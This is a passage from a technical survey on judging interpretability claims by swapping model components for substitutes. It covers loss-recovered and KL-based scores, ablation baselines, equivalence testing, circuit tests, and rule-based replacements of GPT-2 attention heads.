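The score can fall below 0% if the substitute raises the loss more than ablation does, and can exceed 100% if the substitute lowers the loss below the original model's. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for any function inserted at a chosen point in the model, with zero ablation as the baseline.

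That work and many others use the score for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of active units. Testers usually replace a vector in the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Zero ablation is still a common baseline for these tests. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, replaces the whole residual stream at one layer with zeros. This destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the denominator is large and high scores are easy to reach. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats, a substitute that scores 98% still adds 0.2 nats, which raises perplexity by 22%.

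A substitute can get a high score and still noticeably damage the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an autoencoder with 16 million units, swapped into GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. But the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The researchers prefer this comparison because its scale matters to people who train models. However, it requires a reliable curve of loss against training compute, and the effect of a single head would often be too small to detect on that curve. Reporting $L_f$, $L_g$ and $L_{\text{abl}}$ alongside the percentage can prevent some misreadings of the score.

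Effect explained uses the model's outputs instead of its loss. McDougall and colleagues define it as

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_g(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_{\text{abl}}(x)\big)\big]}$$

where $f_{\text{abl}}$ is the model after ablation, which in their case means mean ablation. It has the same form as the ablation score of Bills and colleagues, with a different measure of distance. A substitute scores 100% only if it leaves every output probability unchanged, and no substitute can score higher. The calculation needs no labels, so a tester can run it on any text.

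### A two-bit example

A made-up model small enough to compute by hand shows how the two scores behave. Its inputs are two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the correct label is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The module under test outputs 0 on the input 00, 0.1 on 01 and 10, and 1 on 11. The rest of the model turns this output, $m$, into the logit $4m - 2$, which gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{2-4m})$ that the label is 1.

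One researcher claims that the module computes AND, while another claims that it copies $a$. Mean ablation replaces the module's output with its average, 0.3. The losses below are in nats.

| Input | Label | Original | AND | Copy $a$ | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.371 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.371 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.371 |
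| 11 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.171 |
| Average | | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.571 |

Loss recovered for AND is $(0.571 - 0.127)/(0.571 - 0.155)$, or 107%. For "copy $a$" it is −13%, because being confidently wrong on one input in four raises the loss more than having no information does.

AND scores 107% because the module is a slightly faulty AND gate and the substitute corrects the fault. On 01 and 10, the original model gives label 1 a probability of 0.168, and the swapped model gives it 0.119, which is closer to the correct answer, so the loss improves. Effect explained counts any change in the outputs as damage. The average divergence is 0.0051 nats for AND and 0.229 for mean ablation, which gives AND a score of 98%. The missing 2% is due to the fault, which the claim that the module computes AND leaves out. "Copy $a$" scores −47%.

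The more appropriate score depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that neither helps nor hurts on average. A description that omits the noise completely explains the model's performance, but not its outputs. They nevertheless prefer to compare outputs. One reason is that this takes less data, because the original model gives a whole distribution over next tokens, while a real text gives only one next token. Another is that a mechanism may make the model worse on some inputs but better on others. Leaving that mechanism out of a description may lower the loss on the inputs it makes worse, which would improve the description's score there if the researcher compared losses.

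The example also shows how the baseline affects a false claim. Here are the two substitutes again under all four ablations.

| Ablation | Value written | Loss after ablation | Loss recovered, AND | Loss recovered, copy $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.571 | 107% | −13% |
| Optimal | 0.327 | 0.579 | 107% | −11% |
| Zero | 0 | 0.627 | 106% | 0% |
| Resample | Random output | 0.855 | 104% | 33% |

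The score of the accurate claim hardly changes, but the score of "copy $a$" rises from below zero to a third of the full score. Optimal ablation does slightly more damage than mean ablation here only because the table shows loss on the labels, while the optimal constant is chosen to minimise divergence from the original outputs. Zero ablation fails on input 11 and "copy $a$" fails on input 10, but their average losses are exactly the same, so average loss can't distinguish between them.

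It is also unsafe to compute a percentage for each input and then average the percentages, because inputs on which ablation makes little difference have a small denominator and can dominate the average. In the circuit that Miller and colleagues retested, averaging percentages changed the result substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In the two-bit model, it would give AND 115% and "copy $a$" −152%. Both formulas above avoid this problem by averaging before dividing.

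Now suppose the dataset contains only 00 and 11. "Copy $a$" gives the same output as the module on both, so it recovers 100% of the loss and explains 100% of the effect. So do "copy $b$", AND and OR. No score or baseline can separate them, because they are the same function on this data. In real text, features often occur together much as the two bits do here.

A wrong claim can still score well when the dataset contains a few informative inputs. If one input in a hundred is 10 and the rest are split evenly between 00 and 11, "copy $a$" still recovers 97% of the loss under mean ablation, although it is badly wrong on every 10. Before running a swap, a tester should list the rival claims and check how often they predict different outputs on the dataset. If they rarely do, the tester should report the score on those inputs separately.

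### A head with three different scores

McDougall and colleagues calculated three scores for one attention head, and these differ by more than the AND gate's scores do. Their stripped-down version of the head, which keeps only what their account of copy suppression covers, explains 76.9% of the head's effect by the KL formula. The figure is 82% if they use the net change in loss, and 45% if they use the absolute change in loss on each token, so that improvements don't cancel deteriorations.

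Cancellation is a serious possibility for this head because removing its direct effect on the output improves the loss on almost as many tokens as it worsens. A substitute could therefore match the net change in loss while being wrong on many individual tokens. The low absolute figure comes mostly from tokens where the head makes little difference. Among the tokens where the loss changes most, the same measure is 73.3%.

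KL divergence also misses some changes, as the researchers point out. It weights each token's change in log probability by the probability the original model gave that token, so a change to an improbable token barely counts, even if that token comes next. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001 and the swapped model gives it 0.0001. The loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats. If the lost probability is spread over the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.0014 nats.

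The score a wrong account would get also matters. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same stripping procedure to other heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, parts of it preserved more than 50% of the effect for many of them. Their own head scored 76.9%, higher than any of the others, which supports their account. But the gap between 50% and 76.9% is better evidence for the account than the gap between zero and 76.9%. How large the gap needs to be is a separate decision.

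### Why a close match can still change the outputs

The approximation Asiaee uses for a remainder's effect on the loss also explains these scores. For a small error $\delta$ in the substitute's output, the change in loss, $\Delta L$, is roughly a slope term, $\nabla \cdot \delta$, plus a curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$. The slope term can have either sign, so an error can lower the loss. The curvature term depends on the error's direction as well as its length.

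In the two-bit model, the AND substitute makes an error of −0.1 on the input 01. The slope there is 0.672 and the curvature is 2.236, so

$$\Delta L \approx 0.672 \times (-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.236 \times (-0.1)^2 = -0.0672 + 0.0112 = -0.0560$$

The loss falls by exactly 0.0570 because the slope term outweighs the curvature term. For "copy $a$" on the input 10, the error of 0.9 is too large for the approximation to be accurate. The approximation gives an increase of 1.51 nats, while the real increase is 1.94 nats.

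The same expansion explains why effect explained never rewards an error. The KL divergence from the original outputs is at its minimum, zero, when $\delta = 0$, so its slope there is zero and only the curvature term remains. For AND on 01 that term is the 0.0112 above, against an exact divergence of 0.0102. In a language model, the relevant curvature is

$$H = J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\,J$$

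where $p$ is the vector of original output probabilities and $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the module's output. To this approximation, an error costs nothing if it leaves the logits alone or raises them all by the same amount.

Suppose a module outputs two numbers, with a curvature of 0.02 for the first and 200 for the second. The curvature term adds 0.01 nats to the loss for an error of 1 in the first number, and 1 nat for an error of 0.1 in the second. The second error is a hundred times smaller when squared but raises the loss a hundred times more. Variance explained, the usual measure of how closely a substitute matches, treats the two directions alike. It would be a good guide to the increase in loss only if the slopes were zero and the curvature were the same in every direction. Asiaee shows that the mean is the best constant substitute only under the same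 conditions.

Real language models do not treat all directions alike. Many produce massive activations, a few enormous values at particular token positions, often the start of the text. These values can be mostly independent of the input, but they account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carried about 99.9% of the variance. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

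If a fraction $w$ of the variance lies along one direction and the substitute reproduces that direction almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen, this factor was roughly 890. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the error outside it fell by 33.9%, although the overall variance explained could rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. In the models where one direction dominated, inserting the corrected autoencoders did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

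Among substitutes built the same way, a closer match often means less damage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that squared error followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and the rise in loss, as long as only the autoencoder's size varied. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the errors of autoencoders for a Gemma model into a part that a linear formula could predict and a part that it couldn't. Each part contributed to the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

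In other comparisons, reconstruction error can be almost unrelated to behavioural error. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, prompt by prompt, and found rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 between reconstruction error and two measures of behavioural error. This evidence is indirect, because those measures concern the combined effects of several units rather than a simple swap. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, treats the trade-off between close reconstruction and few active units as necessary but not sufficient for judging them. A hand-written rule is even harder to judge by reconstruction error, since its errors may lie in quite different directions from those of a trained network with the same squared error.

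## Deciding what counts as no change

A substitute almost never matches its module exactly, so the swapped model's outputs will differ at least slightly from the original's. The tester has to decide how large a difference still counts as no change, then show that the real difference is smaller. An ordinary significance test does neither, because it only checks whether the data are compatible with a difference of exactly zero. In a small experiment, they can be compatible with zero even when the real difference is large.

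*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives the example of an earlier study that compared two ways of training a model, scoring each by how well the model separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With two training runs per method, the average scores were 0.702 and 0.708, which is not a significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, and the study counted any difference above 0.01 as important. Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

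Very large experiments have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter is statistically significant. Replacement tests on language models often use more tokens than that.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before running the experiment, the tester fixes a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. With $\Delta$ for the true average difference between the swapped and original models, the test starts by assuming

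$$|\Delta| \ge \delta$$

and passes the substitute only if the data rule this out. In practice, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ and checks that all of it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end, and each allows a 5% chance of error.

Suppose that a swap raises the loss by an average of 0.004 nats, that the per-token differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, and that the test used 10,000 independent tokens. The interval is

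$$0.004 \pm 1.645 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.004 \pm 0.005$$

or about −0.001 to 0.009. The substitute passes with a margin of 0.01 and fails with a margin of 0.005. If the same average and standard deviation came from 400 tokens, the interval would be −0.021 to 0.029, and the test would have shown nothing. Both intervals contain zero, so a significance test would report no significant difference in either case. With a million tokens the interval would be 0.0035 to 0.0045. The difference would then be significant, and the substitute would pass even with a margin of 0.005.

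A good substitute can fail an equivalence test because the sample is too small. With this standard deviation, the interval at 400 tokens extends 0.025 either side of the average, so no result could have passed a margin of 0.01. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a separate verdict, "no difference detected", for intervals that contain zero but are too wide to establish anything. A tester can avoid this by calculating the sample size first. By Knopov and Shvai's approximation, if the true difference is 0.004 nats, a test needs about 15,000 tokens to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.01, and about 560,000 with a margin of 0.005.

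These figures depend on pairing, which means subtracting the two models' losses token by token before computing the standard deviation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Some tokens are much harder to predict than others, but they are hard for both models, so in a replacement test $r$ is usually close to 1. If each model's loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats across tokens and the correlation is 0.995, the paired differences have the standard deviation of 0.30 used above. Without pairing, the interval at 10,000 tokens would be −0.066 to 0.074.

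KL divergence can't be negative, so the tester only needs to check that the upper 95% confidence limit on the average divergence is below the margin.

### Tokens from the same document

The calculation above assumed independent tokens, but tokens from one document are correlated. If a substitute handles code badly, it will probably be wrong on many tokens of the same program, and those errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds.

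If each document has $k$ tokens and any two differences within a document have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent tokens. Suppose the 10,000 tokens came from 20 documents of 500 tokens each, with a correlation of only 0.02. The factor is about 11, so the test has as much information as one with 910 independent tokens. The interval widens to about −0.012 to 0.020, and the substitute no longer passes with a margin of 0.01. Miller found a correction of about this size on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

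The simplest remedy is to resample whole documents, as *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) does for search queries that share a document. In a replacement test, the tester groups the per-token differences by document, draws as many documents as there were originally, with replacement, and keeps every token of each document drawn. The tester then computes the average difference, repeats the draw 10,000 times, and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of those averages as the ends of the 90% interval. When the data no longer record where documents begin and end, the tester can resample blocks of consecutive tokens instead, as *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) does with blocks of 8,192 tokens. This preserves local correlation but can miss links between blocks from the same book.

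Lengthening the documents may not help much. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) scored documents for signs that a model had trained on them. Noise from the choice of tokens accounted for only 9% of the variance for scientific papers, compared with 45% for shorter documents from Wikipedia and StackExchange. If replacement tests behave similarly, a tester with long documents would gain more from adding documents than from using more tokens from each.

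A claim about a method of training substitutes, rather than about one finished substitute, also needs several training runs. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of two training methods in which the analyst resampled only the test items and treated the trained models as fixed. When results varied a lot between runs, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

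### Setting the margin

One option is to set the margin as a fraction of the damage from ablation. If ablating the module raises the loss by 0.1 nats, a 10% margin is 0.01 nats, which requires the whole interval for loss recovered to lie between 90% and 110%. This ties the margin to the module's importance, but also to the type of ablation. For the median component that Li and Janson studied, a substitute could do 90% as much damage as replacing the module's output with the best constant, and still fall within a margin of 10% of the zero-ablation damage.

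Another option is to judge a change against the variation between training seeds, the random numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five designs for the router, the part of a language model that sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The margin for counting two designs as equivalent was 0.03 nats, or about one point of perplexity. The largest difference between two designs was 0.023 nats, compared with 0.013 between two seeds of the same design. All ten pairs of designs counted as equivalent, although six had statistically detectable differences.

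They also included a conventional router as a control that should fail, and it did, with a loss 0.033 nats lower than the best of the five. But the verdicts depended heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.02, the most different pair would have failed, and with 0.05, the control would probably have passed.

The variation between networks trained with different seeds is a poor margin for deciding whether a replacement changed anything. Two such networks can have the same average loss but differ on many individual predictions, while the test is supposed to explain one particular network. The variation also differs greatly between tasks for reasons unrelated to the module. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of BERT pretrained from different seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on one language task and 6.1 on another.

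The third option is to base the margin on how the explanation will be used. A rise of 0.01 nats in loss increases perplexity by 1%, which may be harmless if the tester wants to understand a single head. Someone who plans to replace all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small needs a much smaller margin for each, because 144 such rises would total 1.44 nats if they added up, more than quadrupling the perplexity. It seems best to choose a margin from the intended use and then check it against ablation. If ablating the module also passes the equivalence test, the margin is too wide for the test to be informative about the substitute.

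Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, give an example of a declared rule. They studied networks that predict generator settings for power grids, and repaired faults that made the predictions depend on arbitrary details such as the numbering of the grid's connection points. To check that the repairs had not made the predictions worse, they ran the repaired and released versions on the same 80 or 100 scenarios for each grid, and divided the repaired version's average error by the released version's. They counted the repair as no worse only if the one-sided 95% upper limit of this ratio, from a paired bootstrap, was at most 1.10.

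One repaired model met the rule for accuracy on one of four grids, and for satisfying the grid's physical constraints on two. Nair and colleagues warn that the other results don't show deterioration, because the limits also reflect uncertainty. Their rule is one-sided, so it would accept any improvement. That suits a repair, but a replacement test on average loss needs both an upper and a lower limit, since a substitute that improves the model has also changed it.

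A margin chosen after seeing the interval can always be made wide enough to pass. In the 10,000-token example, any margin above 0.009 would do. Reporting that figure is still useful because readers can apply their own margin, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this for its own results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence. If the margin is partly a matter of judgement, the tester can announce several in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7.

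### When the test assumes sameness

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, brought formal tests to claims about circuits. They examined six published circuits, two of which came from transformers compiled from known programs. Their equivalence test compares the circuit's task score with the full model's on each input and counts how often the circuit wins. With $p$ for the probability that it wins, the starting assumption is

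$$\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

As is usual in hypothesis testing, this test assumes that the circuit and the model are nearly equal, and passes the circuit unless the data provide enough evidence against this. A small dataset therefore makes passing easier. With ten inputs, the test rejects only circuits that win at most once or at least nine times, so a circuit with a true win rate of 20% would pass in 62% of experiments. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

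The test also ignores the size of each win. A circuit that is always worse by a negligible amount fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. The sign test cannot be applied at all when every comparison is a tie. This happened with the two compiled circuits, which produced the same outputs as their models, and Shi and colleagues counted them as passes. The four circuits found in trained models all failed, with win rates of 3%, 7%, 10% and 24%. These results show that the circuits were usually worse at the task than the full models, but not by how much.

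Two more of their tests were similarly strict. One removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. Of the four trained circuits, only the induction circuit passed. The other test looks for unnecessary connections by comparing each with connections added at random. The induction circuit passed this as well, and the published results are inconsistent about whether a circuit for completing Python documentation did. The circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John failed, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect, as could about 50% of those in a circuit that compares years.

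Their remaining tests compare a circuit with random circuits instead of with the full model. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if there is good evidence that it matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do. The Mary-and-John and year-comparison circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. A circuit fails these tests unless there is enough evidence in its favor, so a pass is real evidence. But a pass shows only that the circuit is better than a random one, and a substitute can meet that standard and still change the outputs a great deal.

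### Which output to compare

A margin applies to one measure of the outputs, and a substitute can pass on one measure while failing badly on another. For each common measure, the table gives a made-up case in which that measure shows little or no change. A, B and C are possible next tokens.

| Measure | Change after the swap | What the measure shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4; A comes next | No change | B and C have traded places |
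| KL divergence | Probabilities of A and B go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 nats | The most likely token is different |
| Top-1 agreement | Probabilities of A and B go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 | Full agreement | B is four times as likely |
| Logit difference | Logits of A, B and C go from 5, 2 and 1 to 0, −3 and 1 | A still leads B by 3 | C is now the most likely token |
| Task accuracy | The original is wrong on 10 questions of 100, the swapped model on 10 others | 90% for both | Correctness has changed on 20 questions |

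KL divergence is the best main measure for a claim that the substitute does what the module does on ordinary text, because it compares the whole output distribution and a substitute can't score better by improving the model's predictions. Top-1 agreement is a useful addition if people will use the model's single best answer. Logit difference suits a narrow claim about how the model chooses between two words, provided the tester also checks that one of them is still the most likely token.

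A tester has to choose the measure of change before seeing the results. If the tester tries five measures and reports whichever one passes, a bad substitute gets five chances to pass. This problem doesn't arise if the substitute has to pass on every measure.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

Averaging over inputs can hide a change under any of these measures if the affected inputs are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a systematic case by separating the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, then measuring how often a circuit chose the model's answer in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit's answer counted as a match only if it was the same wrong answer.

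Their main example was GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model chooses between two names. The model got 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong, and they scored circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others. One circuit was the well-known one researchers had assembled by hand. The rest came from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them by estimated effect, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The goal of all three was to match the full model's output probabilities, including on prompts the model gets wrong.

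The table shows the percentage agreement for three ways of replacing everything outside the circuit, first where the model is right and then where it is wrong.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

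With only two candidate names, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2's errors has given the correct answer. A program that always names the right person would agree with GPT-2 on all of its correct answers and none of its errors. Under mean ablation, most of these circuits behave more like that program than like GPT-2.

The usual measures barely reflect this. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit scored 95.6% on average logit difference, measured against an empty circuit. Its overall agreement with the model, calculated from the agreement figures, is 98.8%, and its accuracy is 99.4%, compared with the model's 99.1%. It would easily pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a margin of one percentage point. KL divergence also does little to detect the problem, as the circuits found by minimising it show. The model makes errors on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so those prompts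 contribute little to the average.

Errors might be harder to reproduce simply because the model's answer leads by a smaller margin on those prompts, so a small disturbance can change it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar logit margin. The hand-made circuit under mean ablation still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The gap remained for all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation on this task.

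The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On the Python documentation task, one circuit reproduced more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%). On multiple-choice science questions, close decisions explained much of the gap in several settings. With a circuit of 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but 46.7% on the matched ones, below the 54.9% on errors. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the questions used to find its circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

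Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the missing errors. Several attempts started from an ACDC circuit for the two-name task that, under mean ablation, agreed with the model on 98.7% of its correct answers and 9.3% of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in the search raised agreement on errors to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers. Taking the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong also helped, but no more than adding a constant to the logit of the wrong name, which makes the circuit err more often without explaining why the model errs on particular prompts. Adjusting the circuit to match the model's overall error rate did not reliably recover the particular errors either.

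The most successful remedy was to put missing parts of the network back. The researchers used a search to add 63 outputs of attention heads at particular word positions to the hand-made circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure gave 17.3% to 41.3% agreement on errors, and a constant bias towards the wrong name gave 20.4%. The drop on correct answers may be somewhat larger than this, because a further check on 5,200 prompts found a drop of 0.85 percentage points, above the researchers' limit of 0.5 points.

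The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. This raised overall agreement by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a tester who looked at that figure alone would have seen almost no benefit from adding the 63 outputs.

Some of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. In one sentence, where Courtney "gave a bone to" someone, GPT-2 wrongly predicted "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When the researchers replaced the added heads' information from the object word with information from "snack", the larger circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Much of the effect passed through heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. The hand-made circuit already contained those heads but left out the inputs that sometimes cause them to err.

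These experiments replaced everything outside a circuit, whereas a replacement test swaps one module, so the size of the gap may differ. The same method applies, and it takes little work, because the tester only has to split the test inputs by whether the original model was right and set a margin for each group. Collecting enough errors may require a much larger dataset, though. At GPT-2's error rate on the two-name task, 10,000 prompts contain about 88 errors. If a substitute reproduced 90% of them, the 90% interval for that rate would run from about 85% to 95%.

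## Replacing attention heads with written rules and programs

Attention heads are suited to replacement tests because a head's output is a sum of contributions, one from each token it attends to. A rule can keep some of these contributions, alter others and remove the rest. McDougall and colleagues applied such a rule to one head of GPT-2 Small in 2023, and Hayes and colleagues have since matched every head in several models with a program that a language model wrote.

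### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7, a head in the second-to-last of the model's twelve layers. They claim that on ordinary text it mainly performs copy suppression, which works in three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" because of this prediction. The head then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

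The researchers first looked at the 5% of predictions where removing the head did the most harm. These predictions accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. About 80% of a sample from this group fitted the description. In these cases, the repeated token was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. They found the top ten predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state of the residual stream, as if no layers remained.

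The weights supported the same conclusion. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the direction that represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys for all tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. They then tested the claim in the running model.

### The two filters

When the head at position $i$ attends to position $j$, it adds $c_{ij} = A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the residual stream. Let $w_j$ be the unembedding vector of the token at position $j$, which is the row of the final matrix that produces that token's logit. Apart from a rescaling step, adding $c_{ij}$ changes that logit by $w_j \cdot c_{ij}$.

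The output filter keeps only the part of each contribution that lowers the attended token's own logit:

$$\hat c_{ij} = \frac{\min(0,\; w_j \cdot c_{ij})}{\lVert w_j \rVert^2}\; w_j$$

If attending to "love" also changes the residual stream in an unrelated direction, the filter removes that change. It removes a token's whole contribution if attending to that token raises its logit.

The attention filter ranks the earlier tokens by how strongly the logit lens predicts each one as the next token. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces the others with their average. At position 200, it keeps about ten. In the example about love and war, only "love" passes the filter.

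The scores below are for effect explained, with mean ablation as the baseline.

| What the test applied | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention filter only | 95.2% |
| Output filter only | 81.1% |
| Both filters | 76.9% |
| Both filters, on the 1% of predictions where ablation changes the output most | 88.1% |

The attention filter averages out 95% of the earlier tokens but loses less than 5% of the effect. This is good evidence that the head acts mainly through tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability of coming next. Most of the loss comes from the output filter, so the head's output must do something besides lower the attended token's logit.

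Part of what the rule misses is the suppression of related words. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The output filter keeps some of this effect, because related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, but loses the rest. A rule that covered whole families of words would probably score higher. It would also restrict the head less, so a tester would have to apply it to other heads to see whether their scores rose too.

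### What the filters leave unexplained

Because both filters use the head's real attention weights, they don't test how much the head attends to each token. McDougall and colleagues tested this separately by recomputing the attention to each token from only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, without filtering the head's output. The recomputed attention explained just 25% of the effect.

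They then let the rule also use related words, and fitted a multiplier and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. That raised the score to 61% on text they hadn't used for fitting. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the improved rule contains about 100,000 fitted numbers. The score would presumably have been lower if they had also applied the output filter.

Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still diverged from the original model's by at least 0.1 nats. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than capitalised words make up in ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues infer that their rule missed some cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head has another function. That is plausible, but the rule can't predict when the head will suppress a name, so it doesn't explain that part of the head's behaviour.

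The 76.9% figure also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The filters don't test the rest, which passes through later layers, including another copy-suppressing head in the final layer.

Heads that suppress a repeated word also appear in models other than GPT-2 Small. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for them in three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers mean-ablated every head in turn and picked the one whose removal most weakened the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. The three heads put 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention on the second occurrence of the repeated name. The researchers identified heads that suppress names but did not replace them with a rule, so the paper has no figure comparable to the 76.9%.

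### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes and colleagues tested narrower claims on many more heads. Their programs predict where a head attends but not what it outputs.

In one study, researchers recorded each head's attention patterns on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For several sentences, they listed a sample of token pairs with strong, middling and weak attention. They gave the list to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix. The function could call spaCy, a language-processing library, for grammatical information. This makes some programs less transparent than they look, because spaCy's grammatical analysis normally comes from a trained model.

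Some attention heads can be described with very little code. In one sentence from the prompts, head L0H1 of GPT-2 gave at least 96.8% of every listed token's attention to the token itself. A program that always makes each token attend to itself would describe the head well on that sentence.

The programs went into a shared library of fewer than 1,000, and Hayes and colleagues picked the best match for each head on held-out sentences. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), whose standard form for two matrices of weights is

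$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

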